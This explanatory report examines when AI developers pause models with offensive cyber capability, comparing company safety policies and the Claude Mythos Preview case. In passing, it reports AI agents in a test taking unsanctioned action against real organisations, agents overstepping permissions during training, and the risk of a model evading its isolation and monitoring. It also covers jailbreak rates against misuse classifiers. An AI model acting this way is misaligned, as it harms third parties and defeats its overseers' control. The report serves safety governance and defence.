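# When to pause deployment of AI models with offensive cyber capability

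## What a deployment pause is and what it is meant to prevent

A deployment pause is a decision to stop or withhold some use of a model until a stated condition holds. The pauses discussed here are prompted by offensive cyber capability, which is a model's ability to find, exploit or chain weaknesses in computer systems, whether or not anyone asked it to. A company may find that one of its models is too capable at this for the defences around it to contain. It then has to decide whether to sell the model, let its own staff use it and continue training it, or to stop some of these activities for a time.

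According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, the best models in 2023 could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks, which call for less than a year's experience. In 2025, models began to complete tasks that typically call for ten years' experience or more. They do this as agents, meaning that a language model runs commands on a computer, reads the output and chooses its next step, often for hours without human direction.

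### Flaws, exploits and attack chains

Some software mistakes let an outsider do things the owner never intended, such as reading another user's files. An exploit is working code, or a series of steps, that uses such a flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills. Many known flaws are hard to exploit reliably, which gives owners who are slow to fix them some extra time.

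A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it. No fix exists yet, so even an owner who installs every update promptly remains exposed. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reports that nearly all the large developers treat the discovery of zero-days as a major sign of danger.

A single flaw rarely gets an attacker to the target, so attackers chain several steps together. They might use one flaw to get into an exposed machine, a stolen password to reach the next machine, and another flaw to gain administrator privileges. SecurityWeek reported that in OpenAI's tests, its model GPT-6 Astra combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control of it. Attackers must also plan their steps and remember what they learned from earlier ones. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack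 Scenarios* describes two simulated attacks that AISI built to test these abilities, one of 32 steps against a company network and one of seven against an industrial control system.

Defenders need the same skill. To repair a flaw, they must first find it, and they often write an exploit to prove that it is real and serious. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* says that efficient discovery helps software developers but also lets malicious actors exploit what they find faster and on a larger scale. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI describe three defensive uses in AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*: hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. The UK government has begun to try such models in its own cyber defence, as its case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes.

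Attackers and defenders do not benefit equally from the discovery of a vulnerability. An attacker can use a working exploit at once, while a defender has to write a patch and install it on every affected machine. A pause withholds the model from both, so its value depends partly on what each would have done with the model in the meantime.

### Two ways in which defences fall behind

People who say that AI is outpacing defences may have the developer's own defences in mind, or everybody else's.

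The developer's safeguards are all the measures that keep a capability from causing harm. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, misuse classifiers (separate systems that detect and block harmful requests or outputs), monitoring, isolating the machines on which the model works, and protecting the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Safeguards can fail through misuse, when a user gets around the model's refusals (a "jailbreak"); through theft, since whoever has the weights can run the model with no classifier or monitor attached; or through unauthorised action, when a model does something outside its task or permissions without any malicious user. Unauthorised action has already happened outside the companies. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

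Defences fall behind when organisations cannot repair flaws as fast as models find them. A software maker has to confirm each report, then write, test and publish a repair, and every owner then has to install it. NCSC New Zealand says Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Each one has to go through this process. In its assessment to 2027, the UK's NCSC expected a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that do not. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that by December 2026 the UK agency's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, was urging organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. NCSC New Zealand went further and told organisations to assume that attackers will get in.

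A pause works differently on the two problems. Suppose a developer learns, a week before release, that a simple change of wording gets requests for exploits past its misuse classifier. It can delay the release and retrain the classifier, which closes the gap because the developer controls everything that needs fixing. Safeguards of this kind can improve a good deal from one model to the next. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol declined 59% of cyber-related jailbreak attempts in the company's own testing, while its successor, Astra, declined 91.5%, which still let through about one in twelve.

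Suppose a hospital runs a scanner on an operating system whose maker stopped issuing repairs years ago. If the developer holds its model back for three months, the scanner will be just as vulnerable afterward, and somebody else's model may have found the flaw by then. In July 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, performed on cyber tasks like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, likewise treated Mythos as one of a class of capabilities likely to spread, rather than a single model that someone could contain.

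A hospital with a vulnerable scanner would gain more from taking it off the internet than from a pause in deployment. A pause helps with flaws in other people's systems only if somebody uses the time. For instance, software makers could receive a list of flaws and publish repairs before the model goes on general sale.

### What a developer can stop

Developers rarely stop everything at once. The table orders measures from narrowest to widest, based roughly on how much work or how many users each interrupts.

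| What stops | What this means | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| One workload | A single job, or one kind of job, such as agent tasks that need the internet | All other use of the model |
| External testing | Outside evaluators lose access, or the developer halts tests that run on outside systems | The developer's own work |
| General release | The model does not become available to any customer who wants it | Limited access, internal use, training |
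| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff and systems stop using the model | Isolated safety tests, perhaps training |
| Training | The developer stops changing the model, including in reinforcement learning (RL) runs, where a model acts, receives a score and changes towards higher scores | Use of finished models |
| A released model | Customers lose a model they already rely on | Internal use and training, unless the developer stops these too |

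The broadest measure does not always address the danger in question. Holding back general release keeps a model from malicious customers, but it does not prevent theft of the weights from the developer's servers. Nor does it stop an agent from overstepping its permissions during an RL run, where it executes real commands long before any customer sees it. Withdrawal works only while the model runs solely on machines the developer controls. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the developer has to decide before releasing it.

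A developer can also define what a pause covers by a condition instead of an activity. SecurityWeek reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused development activities on Astra that lacked newly required security controls.

Three other decisions resemble a pause. A delay moves the release to a later date, which the developer may want in order to get more computing power or better market timing, but the model doesn't have to meet any further conditions before release. Limited access makes the model, or its cyber abilities, available only to vetted users, such as firms that check their own code. It often accompanies a pause on general release, so a bank can use a model every day while its public release is paused. In a cancellation, the developer abandons the release or the model and sets no condition for resuming. Companies use these terms loosely in announcements. If a model can be released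 only after a safeguard passes a test, the decision is a pause even if the company calls it a "delay". An announced "pause" with no stated condition may turn out to be a cancellation.

### Trigger, scope, decision-maker and exit condition

Pauses can be compared by asking what started each one, what stopped, who decided, and what had to be true before work resumed.

The trigger for a pause is the finding or event that starts it, such as a test result, an incident, the discovery that a safeguard does not work, or a government order. Developers try to define one kind of trigger in advance by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which their own rules require stronger safeguards. The top two levels in OpenAI's rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, are High and Critical. Developers still need to use judgement when they have thresholds. OpenAI had rated all its earlier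 models no higher than High for cyber, but in August 2026 it warned of a potential shift in capability beyond them, acting on the possibility that a model had reached Critical.

The scope of a pause lists which activities stop, for which versions of the model, and on whose machines. If the scope is vague, staff have to guess whether the pause covers their own project.

The decision-maker is the person or body with the authority to stop the work. A different person or body may have the authority to resume it. For example, a chief executive might halt a release and let a safety committee decide when to restart it. If a government orders the pause, the company may have little control over when it ends.

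The exit condition is what someone must show before the activity resumes. A usable condition specifies a test, the required result and who checks it. "Outside testers fail to get past the classifier in two weeks of trying" meets that standard, but "Once we are confident in our safeguards" leaves the judgement to people who may be eager to restart. The condition must also address the problem that triggered the pause. If an agent broke out of its test environment, a better refusal rate for customers' requests would not justify restarting the tests.

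### How fast the capability is growing

How long a pause can usefully last and how often a developer must test again depend on how fast models improve. AISI has the most closely documented measure of that speed, which it explains in its May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

AISI tests models on self-contained tasks that require finding and exploiting a weakness, for example by taking a compiled program apart or attacking a web application. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Each model can use up to 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). AISI then works out the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model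 from 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

Finally, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. If the horizon doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*D*) in *t* months. In November 2025, AISI estimated *D* at 8 months, or about 2.8-fold growth in a year. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, or nearly 6-fold growth in a year. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then had horizons well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

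The February estimate of the doubling time is fairly robust, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Other estimates are similar. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the software-engineering tests of METR, a research non-profit. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the safety research firm Lyptus Research, working with ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for offensive cyber tasks since 2024.

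The scale is much weaker at the top, where only six of AISI's tasks last eight hours or more and the longest lasts twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so they cannot show how much further its ability goes.

The token cap also makes models look less capable than they are. When AISI repeated the exercise in mid-2026 with up to 50 million tokens per task, the horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 (*More compute, more capability*). For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. The 14-hour figure exceeds the longest task AISI had reported in May, so it probably depends more on the fitted curve than on observed successes. The increase still matters for pauses, because a developer that tests on a small budget can place a model below a threshold that the model would cross with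 a well-funded attacker's budget. A verdict on one version also may not hold for the next, since a later version of Mythos Preview did better in AISI's tests than the one AISI first examined.

AISI published no newer doubling time on its blog through late October 2026. The latest evidence is a test result published on 1 December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models with their cyber safeguards switched off had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network, and it described a "rapid advance" since April. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

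None of these figures translates directly into break-ins at real organisations. The simulated network had no human defenders, and the timed tasks cover only some of the skills that a real attack needs. The security firm Irregular judged in September that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Haigh judged in December that the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees, Help Net Security reported.

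## What the companies' written rules say about stopping

Most large AI developers have published a frontier safety policy, a document that explains how they test models for severe dangers and what they will do if they find one. The first appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that existed by December of that year.

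METR looked for two kinds of stopping rule. Nine of the twelve policies commit the developer not to release a model until suitable safeguards are in place, and eight commit the developer to stop building the model. Six companies have both rules: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42. Amazon, xAI and the Korean firm Naver have only the release rule, Magic and Nvidia have only the development rule, and Cohere has neither.

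These counts are a rough guide because they include any policy with a stopping rule, even if the rule is easy to satisfy or does not mention cyber capability. Naver's policy, for example, covers loss of control and misuse such as biochemical weapons, and METR lists no separate cyber category for it.

Companies adopted these policies voluntarily, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it. A company that ignores its own halting clause could therefore face legal action, so the clause's exact wording matters.

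### Where the companies draw the line

A developer could base its threshold on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a weak indicator of danger. It could instead use the probability and severity of harm, which are what people care about, but nobody can estimate these reliably for a new kind of attack. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most developers base their thresholds on capability, which tracks danger better than computing power does and is easier to test than risk.

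The Forum found that its members' cyber thresholds are mostly variations on two basic thresholds. A model crosses the first when it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, which the industry calls "uplift". It crosses the second when it can carry out an attack from start to finish without human involvement.

The companies agree on little beyond this. The Forum acknowledges that nobody has defined "significant" help and that there is little consensus on what counts as a well-protected target. The companies also rank the same skill differently. Microsoft gives the discovery of new zero-day exploit chains as an example of what could put a model at High, its second-highest level. OpenAI reserves Critical, its top level, for a model that develops zero-day exploits across many hardened systems unaided. A model rated High at one company may therefore differ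 a good deal from one rated High at another.

Most of the thresholds also concern unskilled attackers. The Forum notes that frameworks generally contain little about highly skilled and well-funded groups, such as state hacking teams. These groups may gain less from a model because they already have the expertise, but they could do the most damage with what they gain.

No single test can show that a model has crossed a threshold. The Forum recommends combining evidence from several tests, and lists five tasks on which a model should be compared with existing tools: planning an attack, finding a new zero-day exploit, writing complex malware, gaining greater privileges inside a system, and attacking a hardened target without human help. It does not specify how much evidence is enough. A company therefore has to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold before any of its stopping rules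 apply, and a company that wants to release the model has an incentive to ask for another test before deciding that it has.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains the most explicit instruction to stop. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, replaced a beta version from December 2023. It dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels and kept High and Critical. OpenAI also stopped retesting a model's capability after adding safeguards, a practice it now calls flawed. A model that refuses every request in a test looks harmless, even if a simple jailbreak would bring the ability back. OpenAI now assesses the capability and each safeguard separately.

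OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this either by carrying out entire attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" without a person, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", meaning flaws useful in a real attack.

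A model can also reach Critical in either of two ways. In the first, a model with access to tools develops "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. In the second, it can work out a new way to attack well-protected targets and carry out the whole attack itself, when a person has told it only the broad aim.

At High, OpenAI must do different things at different stages:

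- While it develops the model, it must protect the weights with measures such as strict limits on staff access, round-the-clock monitoring and independent security audits.
- Before it releases the model to customers, it must have safeguards against misuse that meet its High standard.
- Before it uses the model internally on a large scale, it must have safeguards against the model itself causing harm, such as restricted permissions and a second AI system that watches the model's actions.

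Cybersecurity is the only category in which OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for large-scale internal use of a model that reaches High. OpenAI's reason is that a model able to break into software might also get past the isolation and monitoring that the company relies on to control every other risk. The framework doesn't define "large-scale", so it would not clearly require these safeguards if a team of twenty engineers gave a High model access to their own machines.

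Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can argue that its misuse safeguards are good enough by showing that users cannot get the harmful help, that monitoring would catch them before they did much damage, or that the people with access are trustworthy. Possible evidence includes how much effort expert testers need to break a safeguard and how quickly the company fixes a known jailbreak. The framework calls for a pass mark for each safeguard but does not include any. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, objects that the sections on safeguards do not state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

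### What "halt further development" means

For a model at Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this would allow OpenAI to end the halt once it had specified those measures, even if it had not yet built them.

Other passages largely close this loophole by requiring safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while a Critical model is being developed, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Together, the passages mean that to end a halt, OpenAI has to write a standard and then meet it. But OpenAI also decides whether it has met the standard. Its leadership makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains, though the board can reverse that decision.

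Version 2 of OpenAI's framework does not contain the Critical standard. In April 2025 OpenAI had no model at that level, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached it. It had not done so when *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, designated Astra the company's first Critical model.

The framework is also less clear about a model that *might* be Critical. If OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach that level, it must add safeguards during development, but the instruction to halt applies to models that have already reached it. OpenAI explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it paused only part of the work on Astra in August, while the model's level was still uncertain. That seems consistent with the framework's wording, although the phrase "halt further development" alone might suggest a broader stop.

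### The clause about rivals

The framework allows OpenAI to change its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. The argument is that OpenAI's restraint then prevents less harm, because an attacker can use the other model.

Under its own rules, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards only after it rigorously confirms that such a release has happened and judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. OpenAI therefore could not simply copy the least careful company, but it could still lower its standards some way towards that company's, which would make a pause easier to end.

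OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this clause. Its internal safety group considers the risk that other companies' models already create whenever it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce this publicly, so an outsider who could see a formal reduction in its requirements might never learn that a rival's release had changed the outcome of an ordinary decision.

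### The revision OpenAI promised

OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) to "evolve" the framework so that it combines safeguards for training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewrite as already under way.

OpenAI appears not to have published a new version of its framework by late November. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and rated it Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that only a small group of vetted customers received it at first. So for OpenAI, a Critical rating doesn't rule out all deployment. The framework allows such a release if the company judges its safeguards sufficient, and it counts limiting access to trusted users as a safeguard.

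Since August, OpenAI has published descriptions of its new practices. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, says that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes to customers. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. These rules may well be stricter than version 2, but because they are in a blog post, it is harder to tell which of them OpenAI regards as binding and which only describe its current practice.

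OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. It does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks when it announced the new document.

The revision will also have to address models that go beyond the Critical threshold. The EU's Code of Practice, which METR quotes, calls for signatories to define at least one risk level that the model has not reached. The Preparedness Framework has no level above Critical, so a successor to Astra that is far better at breaking into hardened systems would get the same rating. Version 2 does not define the point at which the safeguards OpenAI built for Astra become too weak.

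### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy around a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for what its models could do. When a model crossed a "Capability Threshold", Anthropic had to strengthen its protections to the standard set by the corresponding "Required Safeguards". In its comparison, METR used version 2.2 of the policy and counted Anthropic among the six companies with conditions for halting both deployment and development.

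Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The rewritten policy relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of the company's models.

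Anthropic made the change because of competition. Under the old pledge, it had to compare its model's abilities with its own safeguards to decide whether to pause. Now it must also consider its position in the market. If its safeguards are inadequate and a rival is two months behind, Anthropic must decide whether two months is a significant lead. If it decides that it isn't, the policy does not require a pause.

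Even before February 2026, a model's cyber capability did not automatically trigger a pause under the old pledge. The Frontier Model Forum lists a cyber threshold for Anthropic as of January 2026, describing a model that can "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for instance by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, however, this description belonged to a capability that the company was still investigating. It had no Required Safeguards attached, so it was not a formal threshold under the policy.

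### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, sets them for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum lists one for cyberattacks, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches this level if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

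Google runs early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching a critical capability level. It sets the alert threshold below that level to leave a margin until the next round of testing. When a model sets off an alert, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If the model reaches that level, Google must prepare and review a safety case before releasing the model outside the company.

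The requirements for further development are much lighter. Google's framework requires adequate safeguards against cyber and other misuse only before external release, not before internal use. Training can continue as long as Google considers the weights secure enough, and one way to meet that test is to match the security that other companies apply to similar models. OpenAI, by contrast, requires safeguards against the model's own behaviour before large-scale internal use.

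Google's framework allows it to consider rivals' models in a safety case but does not require it to. If another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker protections, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. OpenAI's special clause requires a public announcement and stronger safeguards than the rival's, while Google's assessment requires neither. Google says that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt them.

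Meta defines its thresholds by outcomes. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta's first cyber outcome is the fully automated takeover of a company-sized network that follows good security practice. The second is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-day vulnerabilities in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them. The third is widespread economic damage through fraud and scams.

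Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its "critical" risk threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. However, Meta bases its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, in wording quoted by METR. If attackers could do the same thing with someone else's model, Meta could argue that its own model does not reach the threshold. OpenAI's framework instead treats a rival's release as a possible reason to change the safeguards.

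xAI's policy covers malicious use, including cyber weapons, and loss of control. METR found a condition for halting deployment but none for halting development. xAI relies more heavily on numerical benchmarks than most developers, which could make a breach easier to identify than a word like "significant" does. But xAI describes its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize". METR also did not list xAI among the companies that commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, or among those that say when and how often they will test. A precise limit is of little use if the test understates what the model can do.

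### One model under five policies

Imagine that a developer gives its newest model ordinary hacking tools and ten well-protected targets, including a web browser, a phone operating system and the software that runs an electricity substation. The model builds working zero-day exploits for seven of them without human help. The developer has tested how well the model refuses harmful requests, but outside experts are only halfway through testing the misuse classifier. The weights are well protected. The developer wants to sell the model next month and start another RL run tomorrow.

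Under OpenAI's framework, this model rates at least High because it has automated the discovery and exploitation of serious flaws. General release has to wait until OpenAI judges the safeguards sufficient. The company's safety group could ask for the tests to be finished, or recommend giving the model only to vetted security firms in the meantime.

Whether tomorrow's training run can go ahead depends on whether the model is Critical. It is unclear whether seven systems count as "many" or whether the exploits cover "all severity levels". The three failures don't rule out a Critical rating, because OpenAI treats any one round of testing as showing the minimum a model can do. If OpenAI decides that the model is Critical, it must halt development until it has a Critical standard, and then meet that standard. Finishing the classifier tests would not be enough, because they concern customers, not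 training.

The other policies restrict the training run less. Google could start it because the weights are secure. Meta would have to stop only if the model reached Meta's critical threshold and the risk could not be reduced, and half-finished tests do not show that. METR found no rule in xAI's policy that would require it to halt development. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic would have no duty to pause unless it had a significant lead.

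| Policy | Requires | Permits | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | No release until misuse safeguards are sufficient; a halt to development if the model is Critical | Release to vetted users if OpenAI judges that safe enough; further training if the model is only High | Whether seven systems are "many"; what the Critical standard contains |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | No pause if Anthropic lacks a significant lead | Further training while a competitor is close behind | What counts as a significant lead; whether cyber capability alone would lead Anthropic to stop |
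| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | A reviewed safety case before external release, if the model reaches the cyber level | Further training with secure weights; a small private release if the safety case supports it | Whether seven exploits imply severe harm; whether, and how much, rivals' models should count |
| Meta | A halt to development if the risk is critical and Meta cannot reduce it | Further development while Meta works on safeguards | Whether the model "uniquely" enables a catastrophe; when Meta must accept that safeguards have failed |
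| xAI | A halt to deployment if the model meets the policy's condition | Further training | Which test results count, and how thoroughly xAI must test |

The answers would change if a rival had released a similar model last week with weak safeguards, even though the hypothetical model would be just as good at breaking into the substation. Google could count the rival's release in favour of releasing its own model, and Meta could argue that its model no longer enables anything unique. OpenAI could lower its requirements, but only after confirming the facts and announcing the change. Under Anthropic's policy, the rival's release would be evidence that Anthropic had no significant lead, and so no duty to pause.

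## Claude Mythos Preview is kept from general release

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests, the company decided this largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic instead offered it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing.

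Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview only from general release. Its staff had been using an early version since 24 February. Before allowing internal use, the company held the model back for 24 hours to check whether it might damage internal systems, a step it had never taken before.

### What Anthropic found in its tests

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple search method. The researchers put a program and its source code on a machine with no internet connection and asked the model to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess. It then wrote a report with a demonstration exploit, or reported that it had found nothing. Many copies worked at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely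 to contain flaws. A final copy checked the reports and threw out trivial bugs.

Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. A thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

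Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, could also find flaws but could rarely exploit them. It found 22 in the Firefox browser in two weeks, as Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*. Given known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages, Opus 4.6 built a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model built 181 working exploits.

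The Firefox test was easier than attacking a real browser because Anthropic left out the sandbox, which isolates a web page's code from the rest of the computer. Almost every successful run also relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had already fixed in a newer version. Anthropic reran the test without those flaws, and Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

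Anthropic also tested the models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the damage on a five-step scale. Mythos Preview reached the top step, full control of the program, on ten fully updated targets. Opus 4.6 got as far as the third step once.

Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. This is an anecdote, but most companies' thresholds concern this kind of help to unskilled people. The model's skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working alone, not from training specifically for exploits, so a developer could build a similar model without meaning to.

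People had checked only a small part of the evidence by April. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, so Anthropic kept the details of nearly all of them secret. For some, it published a hash, a code computed from the description of the flaw. Once Anthropic publishes the description, readers can use the hash to confirm that the text has not changed, but not that the flaw is real or serious.

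### The simulated network attack

AISI provided an outside check by running the model ten times on the institute's 32-step simulated attack, which starts with scouting a company network and ends with taking it over (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of the ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

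In May, AISI tested a later version, which finished in six of ten attempts, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With so few attempts, chance alone could explain the increase from three. But the later version was also the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The April version had gotten stuck in the part of that network made up of ordinary office computers.

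The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, and an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt had a 30% chance and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in five would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. On a real network, though, the first failure might alert somebody. AISI's simulation had no active defenders or defensive tools, and it did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI had also given the model access to the network.

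AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In other outside testing, which Anthropic summarises in the system card, the model found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches, which suggests a similar limit. The evidence is therefore much stronger for a danger to poorly protected organisations than for a danger to everyone.

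### A management decision with a loose exit condition

No written rule required Anthropic to hold the model back. A footnote in the system card states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer did not intend) and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remain low. In a separate report on misalignment, Anthropic rated that risk as very low but higher than for earlier models. The system card covers cyber capability separately from the policy assessment.

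Anthropic's management chose to withhold the model, though Anthropic writes only that "we decided" and doesn't name the person or committee responsible. Acting without a rule let the company respond to a danger its policy had overlooked, but it also lets the company change its mind without breaking any commitment.

According to Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to let users deploy "Mythos-class" models at scale one day. The exit condition was to have safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, which Anthropic planned to try first on a less capable Opus model. The decision was therefore a pause for Mythos-class models, but closer to a cancellation of the general release for Mythos Preview itself.

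In its announcement, Anthropic did not set a standard for these safeguards to meet or say who would check them. On 2 June, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet. Soon afterwards, Anthropic released a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, to the public.

The condition also did not require any patching. Anthropic could have promised to wait until maintainers had fixed a certain share of the flaws, since the programme was meant to give them time to do so.

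### A head start for defenders

Carlini and colleagues compare the model to fuzzers, tools that feed a program large amounts of random input until something breaks. When fuzzers came into wide use, people feared they would help attackers, and attackers did find flaws faster. Today fuzzers are a standard defensive tool. The researchers expect language models to eventually favour defenders too, but warn that attackers could benefit first if developers release models carelessly.

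Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to people who maintain widely used software so that they could repair the software before similar models became common. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months. That is a short time for this work, because Anthropic's disclosure policy gives a maintainer up to 90 days to fix a flaw, and generally allows around 45 more for users to install the fix before the details are published.

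The eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity work, such as searching their own code and open-source code for flaws or testing their systems by attacking them. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within 90 days.

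Anthropic used classifiers to flag three kinds of request from partners: those with almost no innocent use, such as building a computer worm; risky ones that defenders sometimes need, such as developing an exploit; and common ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities. It didn't block these requests, so that partners could carry on with defensive work. Anthropic therefore relied on choosing trustworthy partners and noticing any misuse in time. In a general release, it planned to block the first kind of request and, in most cases, the second. This would also stop many legitimate defenders, which is one reason good enough safeguards were hard to build.

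### Patching did not keep pace

The partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026) reported that about 50 partners had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150. The latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

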